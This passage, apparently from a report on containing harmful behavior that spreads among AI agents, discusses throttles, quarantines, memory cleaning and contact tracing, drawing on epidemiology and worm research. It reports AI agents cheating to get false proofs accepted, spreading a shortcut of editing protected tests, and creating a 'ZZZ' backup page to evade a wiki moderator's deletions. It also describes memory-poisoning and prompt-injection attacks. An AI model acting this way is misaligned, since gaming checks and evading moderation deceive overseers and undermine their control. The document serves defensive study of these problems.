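WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, so it tried to slow false rumors by limiting how widely people could forward any message. In *More changes to forwarding*, the company announced that it would test a forwarding limit for all users, with a lower limit of five chats at once in India. Groups could have up to 256 members at the time, so forwarding a message once to five groups could still reach nearly 1,300 people.

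In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) estimated the effect of forwarding limits using data from public political groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They tracked 784,000 distinct images across about 6,500 groups and built a network for each country from the overlaps in group membership. They then simulated how messages spread when a user who received one might start sharing it with at most 5, 20 or 256 groups.

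A limit of five delayed the spread about tenfold compared with a limit of 256, according to the paper's results, or up to a hundredfold, according to its conclusions. But highly viral content still reached nearly everyone. This outcome is hard to avoid in the basic model because users who start sharing never stop, so a lower rate of sharing mostly changes when the message arrives.

In another version, Melo and colleagues gave each message a limited lifetime and kept the limit at five groups. A message that lasted 100 simulation steps reached more than half of the users, and when a message lasted 150 steps, almost all users usually shared it. At around 50 steps, many users had received the message but not yet passed it on. The researchers suggest switching off forwarding for the message at that stage.

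There may be little time to intervene. When Melo and colleagues used the intervals between real posts in India, the simulated message reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five. In Indonesia, it took over two weeks to reach more than 80%. India's data is the closest of the three countries' to a network of agents because it contained the most automated, spam-like posting.

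WhatsApp's own measurements suggest larger effects, but they cover forwards rather than readers. The company said its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide, as 9to5Google (2020) reported. If harmful exposures fell by the same share, the limits would stop only messages with an R below about 1.33. In April 2020, WhatsApp began letting users send a message that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. Within two weeks, these "highly forwarded" messages fell by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

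WhatsApp made that measurement itself, without a comparison group. The period also fell in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the news people wanted to share was changing quickly. The drop shows that people forward less when forwarding takes more effort, but it does not show how many fewer people saw a false claim. Some people may have copied the text into a new message, which would not count as a forward.

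Later research gives reasons for caution about limits that depend on recognizing a viral item. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) found that people shared media beyond the limits, and that 59% of the duplicated content that should have been labeled "forwarded many times" was not. Agents tend to reword techniques, which would make this problem worse because a counter that looks for exact copies starts again with each new version.

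Harmful messages have also continued to spread further than others under the limits. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025) analyzed 5.2 million messages that people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated from nearly 6,000 groups in 2023 and 2024. A fact-checker labeled items that had already gone viral. Those containing misinformation, hate speech or propaganda had spread through longer chains, and to more groups at each step, than viral greetings, advertisements and news. The study has no data from before the limits, so it doesn't show how much they helped. Still, a limit that treats all content alike allows the most contagious content to keep spreading further than the rest.

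### Slower agreement is not greater resistance

Sparser networks can considerably slow agreement among AI agents. In their naming game, Passaro and colleagues compared a fully mixed population, in which any two agents could meet, with one in which each agent had four fixed contacts. Agents based on the model QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to settle on a word in the sparse network, depending on the words used.

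Most of the delay disappeared once agents had a few more contacts. With 16 contacts each, the QwQ populations took at most 1.8 times as long as the fully mixed one, and with 256 the difference was at most 5%. An operator who cuts each agent's contacts from 256 to 100 should therefore expect little delay of this kind. Agents based on GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same general pattern, but those based on Llama 3.1 70B were sometimes faster in the sparse network.

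Keeping the same neighbors also added to the delay. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every meeting, without changing how many contacts each agent had, agreement typically came 14% sooner, and 45% sooner in the ten slowest cases. Fixed teams can keep local habits that differ from the rest of the population's, while agents that rotate between teams spread habits from one team to another.

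Yet established conventions were often easier to overturn in the sparse networks. The table gives the median share of randomly positioned agents that had to insist on the other word to change the convention.

| Model | Preferred word, four contacts each | Preferred word, fully mixed | Other word, four contacts each | Other word, fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
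| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The "preferred" word is the one that fully mixed agents tended to choose when they started with no convention. In the sparse network, conventions among GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents were easier to overturn whichever word they had settled on. QwQ agents' conventions were clearly easier to overturn there only when they had settled on the less preferred word. Llama agents' conventions were harder to overturn there when they had settled on their preferred word.

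The difference probably arises because a network exposes some agents to the new word much more often than others. If 5% of agents insist on a new word in a fully mixed population, everyone hears it from them in about one meeting in twenty, which is rarely enough to change anyone's choice. In a network where each agent has four contacts, most agents have no insistent neighbor, but about 1.4% have two or more and hear the new word in at least half of their meetings. Those agents can switch first and then influence their other neighbors. The change may spread slowly between neighborhoods, but it takes fewer insistent agents to start it.

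Sparse links even let agents reach some agreements that they otherwise could not. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never settled on one word in populations of 1,000 or more where any agent could interact with any other, but they did in every run where each agent had four fixed contacts. An operator therefore can't assume that removing links makes a population safer when a behavior needs reinforcement to spread. Fewer exposures still lower R for a behavior that one exposure can pass on, such as a working shortcut.

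### Choosing limits for a network of agents

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a rate limit slows the spread of harmful behavior among live AI agents. Niu and colleagues studied a fixed total per sender, but only in theory and simulation. Developers cap agents' activity for other reasons. *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents investigate which of them caused a failure, allows each agent eight calls to its model and then makes it vote. The cap is meant to limit costs and prevent endless consultation. An operator who wants to slow an outbreak has to work out the rate limit's settings from the network's own logs.

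One place to start is the time a reviewer needs. Suppose the number of affected agents doubles every 10 minutes and a reviewer takes two hours to respond. One affected agent could become about 4,000, if the network has that many. To keep the number at eight, which is three doublings, the operator has to stretch the doubling time to 40 minutes, a fourfold slowdown. In general,

slowdown needed = response time / (doubling time × number of doublings allowed).

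If the reviewer is away for 12 hours overnight, meeting the same target requires slowing agents 24-fold, which few projects could tolerate. No throttle is needed if the reviewer responds within half an hour. Paying for faster review may therefore cost less than slowing every agent.

In the DeepMind case, a tenfold slowdown would have stretched the 27-minute spread to four and a half hours. That would have given someone on duty time to intervene, but only if an alarm had alerted them. Otherwise, the delay would just have postponed the damage. The worm throttle provided both a delay and an alarm, since a long queue slowed the worm and revealed it.

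An operator can limit the total number of agents that read an item before review, instead of the rate at which they read it, so that containment doesn't depend on the reviewer's speed. Suppose a shared library hides each new item after five agents have read it, until someone approves it. If one reader in ten adopts a harmful technique and each adopter posts one new version, R is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, however long the review takes. This works even if agents reword the technique. But if each adopter posts three versions, R returns to 1.5, so the operator also has to cap how many unreviewed items each agent can have in the library. The reader limit also has to be lower for more tempting techniques. If 35% of readers adopt the technique, as happened among the DeepMind agents that noticed the cheating, the limit has to be two readers or fewer to keep R below 1, even with one new version per adopter.

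Hiding an item is stricter than ranking it lower. Lower ranking might be enough for agents that browse casually, but a stuck agent may search until it finds something that works.

Any of these limits will also slow legitimate bursts of work. A coordinator that assigns tasks to thirty agents at the start of a project looks much like a spreading worm. If it can write to five agents at once and then to one new agent a minute, the last agent waits 25 minutes for its task. Twycross and Williamson reported no complaints from the researchers who tried their throttle, but a one-second wait for a web page is much easier to overlook than a 25-minute wait for a task. Engineers later reduced false alarms by averaging the queue's length over time, so that a short burst would not trigger the block.

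For AI agents, the operator can approve a project's expected contacts in advance and apply the cap only to all other contacts. The coordinator can then hand out tasks without delay, but it can also pass on anything it has picked up to all thirty agents. The exemption is safer if it covers only task assignments and the limits still apply to text the coordinator relays from other agents.

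## Quarantining contaminated messages, memories and files

In a content quarantine, the operator holds back, removes or cleans a suspect message, memory or file while the agents keep working. Throttles, by contrast, slow harmless and harmful content alike. In the bug-fixing example, preventing half of the harmful exposures would lower R from 1.5 to 0.75. A mediocre detector can therefore be good enough if the operator acts before most agents have read the item and finds the copies they made.

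### From suspicion to release

A quarantine has five steps:

1. Detect a suspect item. A filter, a person or another agent flags it, perhaps because it urges readers to pass it on, or because a second test rejects a result that the first test accepted.
2. Hold the item. If it has not reached anyone, the system delays delivery. If agents can already read it, the system hides it from all of them and keeps a copy for review.
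3. Trace the copies. The operator lists the sessions that read the item, searches what they wrote afterward, and repeats the search for anyone who read that.
4. Clean every place that holds a copy, including shared stores, memory files and open conversations.
5. Release whatever the reviewer judges harmless, put it back where it was, and tell the agents that missed it.

Holding an item before delivery prevents all the exposures it would have caused, while removing it later prevents only those still to come. But checking everything before delivery would delay all the agents' work, so an operator can reserve the strictest checks for items with many readers. In a team of 30 agents, a bad line in the shared notes can expose 29 of them, while a bad private message exposes one.

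Most quarantined items will probably be harmless, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose agents send 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 3% of the rest. It holds 18 harmful messages and about 299 harmless ones. At two minutes each, a reviewer needs more than ten hours to review them. A second, independent check that confirms 90% of the harmful messages and clears 90% of the harmless ones would leave about 46 for the reviewer, which would take about an hour and a half. The two checks together catch 81% of the harmful messages instead of 90%, so R in the bug-fixing example would be about 0.29 instead of 0.15. The second check still seems worthwhile, because both values are far below 1 and agents that wait all day for ordinary messages have a reason to look for another channel.

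Tracing contamination has to include which agents read an item as well as what the item said. A search for identical text misses an agent that described the technique in its own words, as DeepMind's agents did when they wrote in their own reference files how to get false proofs accepted. A log of reads would at least have shown which agents opened a false proof, and therefore which files to inspect first.

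### Copies that agents reload

Deleting a harmful message does not help an agent that has already saved its content. Suppose an agent reads the note about editing tests and adds a one-line summary to its memory file. The operator then deletes the note, and the agent's session ends. The next session loads the memory file before starting work, so the new agent begins with the shortcut in its instructions and may post it to the team's notes again. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chain experiment, most of the later affected agents carried the planted material in such a file, so deleting messages would not have removed it.

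The safe order is to stop the session, clean its files and every shared store it reads, and only then start a new one. If the operator cleans the file while the session is still running, the agent can write the contaminated line back from its conversation. A new session started before the cleaning loads the contaminated file.

Backups, caches and version histories can also keep copies of contaminated content. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026) describes a German wiki where OpenAI's agents exchanged answers. The wiki stored every edit longer than 64 characters, and the researchers used this history to reconstruct pages that a moderator had deleted. Agents with access to such a history could do the same.

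Restoring all files from a backup made before the first exposure avoids the search for contaminated copies, but it discards the legitimate work done since. An operator who has traced the copies can restore only the affected files and keep the rest.

### How quickly a quarantine has to act

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, calculated how fast a defense must react to contain a computer worm. Their model was Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours in July 2001. In the simulation, each infected computer tried ten random internet addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable computer it found. The researchers compared two defenses:

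- Address blocking: a fixed time after a computer becomes infected, all the others start ignoring it.
- Content filtering: a fixed time after the first infection, all computers start rejecting the worm's content, whoever sends it.

A defense counted as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable computers after 24 hours, with 95% certainty. To meet that standard, address blocking had to react within 20 minutes, while content filtering could take two hours.

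The 20-minute limit corresponds to the epidemic threshold, where R equals 1. About one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer, so at ten attempts a second an infected computer found a new victim roughly every 20 minutes. An infected computer that is blocked sooner infects fewer than one other on average, so R is below 1. With any longer delay, the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable computer.

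Content filtering can start later than address blocking because one alert covers every sender. The worm multiplies about 400-fold in two hours, but 400 computers are still only about 0.1% of the total. Faster worms leave less time for either defense. At 100 attempts a second, keeping infections to 10% meant starting address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

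The same calculation gives deadlines for the bug-fixing agents. An affected agent converts 0.3 others an hour and recovers after five hours on average. If the operator blocks each affected agent's text T hours after it adopts the shortcut, then

R = 1.5 × (1 − e^(−T/5)),

which is below 1 if T is less than about 5.5 hours. This assumes that the operator also hides what the agent has already posted. A filter that recognizes the shortcut in any agent's text could start 21 hours after the first adoption, when about eight agents would be affected on average, and still stop further spread.

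Content filtering works better than address blocking only if the filter can recognize the content. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm changed its content with every infection, the filter would need a new description for each infected computer and would do no better than address blocking. Agents often reword what they pass on, so a filter for them should look for what a text leads its readers to do, such as edit a protected test, rather than for particular phrases.

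Incomplete coverage weakened the defense even when it reacted quickly. With filters on three-quarters of customer networks and a two-hour reaction time, Code-Red still infected over 25% of vulnerable computers. Filters at the 40 best-connected networks kept it below 5%, because most traffic passed through them. Filters at the 100 best-connected networks covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable computers, but they could not keep infections below 18% against a worm making 100 attempts a second, however fast they reacted. Each machine infected by such a worm finds a vulnerable computer about 700 times a day, so the unfiltered 1% of paths allows about seven new infections per machine a day.

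This supports filtering agents' shared boards and libraries first. It also means quarantining the main board may fail in a fast outbreak if private messages or an overlooked cache remain unfiltered.

### Corrections that arrive late

Social networks offer evidence of the harm caused by delay. On X, formerly Twitter, users can write a correction called a Community Note, which appears under a post once enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A note is milder than a quarantine because it leaves the post in place, but like a quarantine, it works only on people who have not yet seen the post.

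Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* that a note reduced a post's later reposts by 46.1%, but reduced reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts expected without a note happened before the note appeared. Notes that appeared earlier had larger effects.

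In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) studied the program as a whole and found no evidence that introducing it reduced engagement with misleading posts. They suggest that notes come too late to act when posts spread fastest. The two results are compatible, because notes can work well on the posts they reach and still have little effect on total engagement with misleading posts.

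ISD, a research organization that studies online extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. In a sample of widely shared false claims about the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. If one post in ten gets a note and loses 11.6% of its reposts as a result, total reposts fall by just over 1%, which would be hard to detect.

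A visible correction may also lead authors to withdraw what they wrote. The University of Rochester reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with a public correction than posts with only a private one, and links this to concern for their reputation. An operator could likewise tell an agent that its note is in quarantine and ask it to list or remove any copies. But reputation may matter little to an agent whose session ends with its task, so the operator would still have to check for remaining copies.

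### Content that moves elsewhere

Blocking an item in one place can leave it circulating in others. *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared posts that Twitter had blocked users from sharing, posts it had labeled with a warning, and posts it had left alone. Blocking limited a post's spread on Twitter, but the blocked messages were posted more often and got more visibility on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit than the other messages did. Labeled posts spread further on Twitter than those without labels.

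The comparison does not show that blocking pushed messages onto other sites or that labels helped posts spread. Twitter probably chose to act on the most inflammatory claims, which would have attracted more attention anyway. To estimate the causal effect, researchers would need to compare similar posts that Twitter had blocked or left alone for reasons unrelated to their appeal. The study does show that a platform's own data can make a block look more successful than it was, because the data omit copies on other sites.

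AI agents provide more direct evidence of evasion. Willison recounts that on June 2, 2026, a moderator of the German wiki DSEWiki noticed and removed the agents' first link collections. On June 19, one agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that it would be reached last, and posted a notice telling other agents where to look if the original vanished. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes the burden on the site's volunteers, who spent part of June deleting pages that machines could produce much faster than the volunteers could remove them.

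The agent's notice links the backup to the deletions, so this is clearer evidence of a response than the Twitter comparison. It is still one episode, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents used the backup. Agents also left material on other sites. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Sydney Von Arx's group had found credible signs of agent activity on 23 previously unreported sites, and she considered every estimate incomplete. There is no evidence that the deletions drove agents to those sites, and some may have been in use earlier. But cleaning DSEWiki would not have removed the material on them.

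The alphabetical sweep gave the agents time because they could still write while the moderator deleted pages. An operator who controls the store can avoid this by making it read-only, then hiding all suspect pages together before reviewing and deleting them. The agents' operator usually cannot do this on a public website, so it has to stop the agents from writing there and contact the site's owner. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told the same reporters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

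### A mass deletion on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, removed unwanted posts on a much larger scale. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, compared posts they downloaded on February 9, 2026, with those they downloaded a week later, and found that the platform had deleted 57,093 posts in between. About 87% of the deleted posts contained words typical of spam, mostly from schemes to create cryptocurrency tokens. The platform removed 89% of the 57,113 posts that agents published on February 9.

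The cleanup cut the share of spam among posts from February 7 to 9 from 62.6% to 1.0%. Among posts from the following week, the share was 1.9%. The platform also limited how often agents could post, so deletion may not be the only reason the rate was low afterward.

Moltbook's spam was easy to recognize because it repeated the same few words. The researchers measured it with a keyword list, which would miss spam in new wording. The study also doesn't show how many of the roughly 7,500 deleted posts without those keywords were harmless. An operator running a similar cleanup would need to review a sample of such posts to estimate how much useful material it had removed.

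Activity did not recover after the cleanup. The average post received 31.7 comments in Moltbook's first eleven days, 8.3 during the spam crisis, and 1.7 in the week after it. Deletion probably did not cause this decline, since daily posting was already falling before the crisis and many agents' owners may have lost interest as the novelty wore off. Still, an operator should not judge a quarantine only by how much it deletes, because removing bad content does not necessarily revive discussion.

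### A cure that spreads

All these quarantines depend on someone finding each copy. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defense that instead spreads from agent to agent, as the attack does. The attack passes a doctored image between agents' memories and makes agents that retrieve it produce harmful answers.

In each round of the simulation, half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer. Each questioner retrieves an image from its memory and sends it to a randomly chosen partner, which stores it. If r is the share of agents affected, β is the chance that an affected questioner converts its partner, and γ is an affected agent's chance of recovering in a round, then the affected share changes at the rate

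dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr.

The first term counts new conversions. An affected agent is the questioner half the time, and its partner is still unaffected with probability 1 − r. The second term counts recoveries. The two balance when β(1 − r)/2 = γ, which gives a long-run share of

r = 1 − 2γ/β.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the attack settles at 75% of agents. Doubling the recovery rate γ lowers this to 50%. The long-run share is 1 − 1/R, where R = β/(2γ). As usual, the attack dies out if R falls below 1, which here means β below 2γ.

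Cowpox is meant to lower β and raise γ. The defender controls only a few agents, which ask a language model to check their own answers. When one of these agents finds a harmful answer, it replaces the image that led to the answer with a harmless "cure". The cure is designed to rank above the original whenever an agent's recent conversations resemble the harmful ones, so other agents retrieve it and pass it on. Wu, Zhang and colleagues show that in their model the attack dies out if the cure converts affected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones.

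They tested Cowpox on 128 agents, of which the defender controlled four.

| | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share affected in any round | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Share affected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Share affected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

Cowpox almost eliminated the attack but prevented few agents from being affected in the first place. The attack spread freely until it reached one of the four defended agents, and the cure began to spread only then. If an affected agent can delete data or submit false results within minutes, recovery 20 rounds later may be too late. When the defender controlled 16 agents, the cure appeared sooner and the peak share of affected agents fell to about 40%.

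The detector did not have to be very accurate. When it checked single answers, it missed harmful ones in 12.5% of all cases and raised false alarms in 2.8%. Checking three answers in a row cut misses to 3.0% but increased false alarms to 7.9%. The researchers argue that misses matter little because a defended agent usually encounters the harmful image several times, and that false alarms matter little because so few agents run the detector. The argument about false alarms is weaker, since a mistaken cure can also spread to other agents.

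Protection was temporary, because agents could store only ten images and eventually discarded the cure. The researchers also tested an attacker that built a new image from the cure. The new image caused a second outbreak, but with a much lower peak than the first. The researchers acknowledge that agents sharing one or two cures may keep returning to the same topics, and that a cure cannot restore all the information lost.

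### Cleaning each memory separately

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) objects to a shared cure mainly because it reduces variety. If one image dominates every agent's memory, the agents stop producing the harmful answers but all retrieve the same content. The paper measures variety with entropy, which is high when agents retrieve many different images about equally often and zero when they all retrieve the same one. Over 64 rounds, agents with Cowpox averaged 41–60% of the entropy of an unattacked network, compared with 27–29% for agents with no defense.

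Their alternative has each agent inspect its own memory before it talks to others:

1. The agent rehearses short conversations while playing several different characters.
2. It checks how varied the retrieved images and the answers are. A healthy agent's choices vary with the character, while an affected agent keeps returning to the same image and similar answers.
3. If both measures are unusually low and the agent's behavior has just changed sharply, it deletes the newest item.
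4. If both are low but its behavior is stable, the harmful item has probably been there for some time. The agent splits its memory in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting any half that looks contaminated until at most three items remain. It deletes those.

If one item among 1,000 is harmful, nine rounds of splitting narrow the search to three or fewer items. The method therefore does not need a description of the harmful item or a list of all its copies.

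In the main tests, at most 5.47% of agents (7 of 128) were ever counted as affected. In most of these tests none were, because the cleaning removed every harmful image planted at the start before the agents first talked to one another. With Cowpox, 94.5–100% were affected at some point in the same tests. The researchers also tested the cleaning step on 1,000 agents, most of which had one or two harmful images in memory. It removed 97.7% of the harmful images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. Deleting only the newer half of each memory removed 51.7% of the harmful images, because the others were among older items. An operator who undoes only an agent's latest changes would also miss older harmful items.

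The cleaning preserved all of the normal variety with the main model, but not with every model. With InternVL2-8B, agents averaged 54% of the normal entropy after 64 rounds, compared with 18% with Cowpox. The comparison across models also needs checking, because two of the four models have published infection rates that are identical to the last digit, both with Cowpox and without any defense.

The check wrongly flagged about 6–7% of healthy agents, so in a mostly healthy network, most flagged agents would be healthy. In a network of 1,000 agents with ten affected, it would flag roughly 60 to 70 healthy agents and at most ten affected ones. Each flagged agent could lose harmless memories, so agents should move suspect items to a store they cannot read, where a reviewer can recover them, instead of deleting them. The rehearsals also roughly doubled the running time.

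Both defenses were built for small vision models and for an attack that works by making agents retrieve one image constantly. A saved shortcut for getting past failing tests may not show up as frequent retrieval, because an agent might consult it only when stuck. Healthy coding agents also have good reason to retrieve the same manual repeatedly. To detect shortcuts, an operator could still split the agent's memory, but give copies of the agent different halves and a hard practice task, then check which copies cheat.

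## Finding and isolating affected agents

An affected agent that is still running can post quarantined content again. The operator can stop this by isolating the agent, which means cutting its links to the others. That requires recognizing that the agent is affected, and tracing which agents it reached and which one it learned from. Once the operator has cleaned an isolated agent's memory and files, the agent can rejoin the network. This all takes time, and undetected affected agents keep spreading the behavior in the meantime.

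### How much spread happens before the first sign

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when isolating sick people is enough to stop an epidemic. The answer depends on R and on θ, the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms, either yet or at all. If health workers isolate everyone the moment symptoms appear, and isolation works perfectly, each case infects only θR others. The epidemic therefore declines if

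θ < 1/R.

If isolation prevents only a share ε of the later transmission, the reproduction number becomes

R × [1 − ε(1 − θ)].

Fraser and colleagues estimate that each person with SARS in Hong Kong infected 2–4 others on average (R), and that less than 11% of transmission happened before symptoms (θ). Prompt isolation alone could therefore have brought R below 0.5. For pandemic influenza, they estimate that 30–50% of transmission happens before symptoms, so isolation alone could stop a strain only if its R were below about 2 to 3.3.

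An agent's first symptom is whatever the operator's monitor can detect. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when an agent edits a protected test. An agent that reads about the shortcut may recommend it to others right away but not use it until it next gets stuck. In the bug-fixing example, each affected agent exposes 15 others over five hours and R is 1.5, so isolation can bring R below 1 only if fewer than ten of those exposures happen before the agent first edits a protected test.

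| Exposures before the first edit | R if isolation is perfect | R if it prevents 90% of later spread | R if it prevents 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 15 (θ = 20%) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 9 of 15 (θ = 60%) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 12 of 15 (θ = 80%) | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.28 |

A slow response has the same effect as a late symptom. At three exposures an hour, taking an hour to act on each alarm moves an operator from the second row to the third. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI detected suspicious activity only about a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. θ was effectively 100%, so isolating agents after detection could not have prevented any of the spread.

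The operator can lower θ by acting on an earlier sign. For smallpox, Fraser and colleagues write that θ depends on whether doctors isolate patients at the first fever or wait for the rash. A monitor for agents could look for messages that recommend the shortcut, instead of waiting for an edited test. But early signs are less specific to the harmful behavior. In Google DeepMind's run, 14 agents cheated, while 24 refused and tried to raise the alarm. A monitor that flagged every agent writing about the false proofs could have isolated more whistleblowers than cheaters.

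An operator can estimate θ from logs of earlier outbreaks by calculating the share of conversions caused by agents that had not yet triggered the monitor.

### Tracing an agent's contacts

When θ is too high for isolation alone, the operator also has to find affected agents that show no signs yet. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes contact tracing as a middle course between treating only the known cases, which often fails, and treating the whole population, which is expensive. Tracing works because hidden cases are most likely to be among the contacts of known ones. Health workers used it successfully against smallpox and SARS, but it failed in Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic.

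In the last row of the table, perfect isolation leaves R at 1.2. If the operator also finds a quarter of the newly converted agents before they expose anyone, R falls to 0.9. Even partial tracing can help a lot when R is near 1. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulated bird flu among farm workers, assuming that R was 1.1, that 40% of cases had no symptoms, and that health workers traced 40% of contacts. Tracing and self-isolation reduced the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10.

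When R is higher, tracing and isolation can tolerate much less transmission before symptoms. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a COVID-19 model in which, for R above 2.5, they succeeded when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. Fraser and colleagues' condition would allow up to 40% at an R of 2.5, but it assumes instant and perfect isolation. An operator should therefore treat 1/R as an upper limit on θ and aim well below it.

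Tracing has to be faster than the spread. The number of cases doubles in roughly

0.69 × generation time / (R − 1),

where the generation time is the average gap between an agent's own conversion and the conversions it causes. With an R of 1.5 and a generation time of 20 minutes, the number of affected agents doubles every 28 minutes. A person who needed two hours to trace one agent's contacts would finish with about 20 times as many affected agents in the network. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, make the same point about fast diseases, whose carriers have often infected others by the time a tracer calls. Software can do this work for agents in seconds if the logs record who read what.

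Thompson and colleagues also recommend tracing backward from a case to its source, because this can reveal the people or places responsible for many infections. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* argues for tracing in both directions. Among agents, a backward trace will often end at a shared file, and the operator can then use the file's read log to identify every agent to check.

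Starting from the file also avoids a weakness of contact tracing. In simulations by Fraser and colleagues, tracing worked less well than their formula predicted when isolation was imperfect, because nobody traces the contacts of a case that health workers have missed. A file's read log lists its readers even if no monitor has flagged its author.

### Scoring agents and cutting their links

Researchers have begun to automate these steps for AI agents. Their experiments mostly use three attacks. In prompt injection, some agents receive instructions to argue for a wrong answer. In a tool attack, a tool's output contains harmful instructions. In a memory attack, an agent's memory contains false information. The agents then exchange messages for several rounds in a chain, tree, star or random network. The main measure is the attack success rate, usually the share of agents that give wrong or harmful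 output.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a system that isolates suspects after each round:

1. It draws a graph in which agents are nodes and messages are links, and converts the text of each into numbers.
2. A graph neural network, which combines data about each agent with data about the agents that write to it, estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker.
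3. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it judges risky. They can still receive messages.

Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on labeled conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents and tested it with five models. The defense helped most where the attack spread most. In a star-shaped network of DeepSeek-V3 agents answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate rose from 25% to 74% in three rounds without a defense, but reached only 29% with G-Safeguard. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, tool attacks succeeded more often with the defense than without it in all four layouts (25% versus 17% in the star). Cutting links may have silenced honest agents that would have helped others resist, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

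A version of G-Safeguard trained on teams of eight agents also worked on networks of 20 to 80 agents without retraining. With 80 agents, it lowered the attack success rate after three rounds from 23% to 2%. In a separate test on teams with assigned roles, it recognized attackers with over 80% accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared G-Safeguard only with having no defense. They acknowledge that it cannot prevent the first conversions because it needs a round of messages before it can act.

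### Separating attackers from the agents they convert

G-Safeguard looks for the original attackers, but the agents they convert can keep an outbreak going. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that dealt only with the attackers. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when the defense also dealt with the converted agents.

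The INFA-Guard system gives each agent one score for being an attacker and another for being a convert. Converts change their position, so the system looks for them by comparing each agent's latest reply with its previous reply and with the average of its replies so far. It then checks the scores against the contact network. Since a convert must have caught the behavior from a neighbor, the system clears a suspect that has no suspicious neighbor, is more than two links from any known attacker, and has a score that isn't rising noticeably. If a suspect has no suspicious neighbor but fails either of the other two conditions, the system keeps it flagged and also flags its most suspicious neighbor.

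INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, and has a language model rewrite the replies of agents that attackers have converted. Zhou and colleagues compared it with six other defenses, using agents based on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B. In random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents under memory attack, the attack success rate was 38% with no defense, 18% with G-Safeguard and 6% with INFA-Guard. The majority of agents reached the right answer on 63% of tasks with no defense, 83% with G-Safeguard and 97% with INFA-Guard. INFA-Guard added 7% to the text the models read and 9% to the text they wrote.

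Some of this improvement may have come from better answers rather than better containment. The system rewrites replies with GPT-4o, which is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and instructs it to give the correct answer. An operator whose agents already run the strongest available model would not get this benefit. Zhou and colleagues don't report detection accuracy, so it is unclear how many clean agents the system flagged.

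INFA-Guard's gains were smaller in larger networks. It lowered the attack success rate from 21% to 9% with 20 agents and from 17% to 9% with 50. At these sizes, Zhou and colleagues compared it only with no defense.

### Following the spread back to its source

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, automated contact tracing. Their graph has a separate node for each agent in each round, so it records when an agent changed as well as whom it talked to. PropGuard works as follows:

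1. A quick scoring model reads only the agents' replies and picks the three most suspicious nodes.
2. An inspector, a small language model trained for this task, starts from each of these nodes and moves through connected ones. It reads messages, memories and tool outputs, and decides after each step whether to continue.
3. A second language model judges which of the collected nodes are harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
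4. PropGuard treats harmful nodes with no harmful predecessor as sources and repairs them, for instance by cleaning a memory or generating a new reply.
5. It reruns every later step that depended on a source, in the original order.

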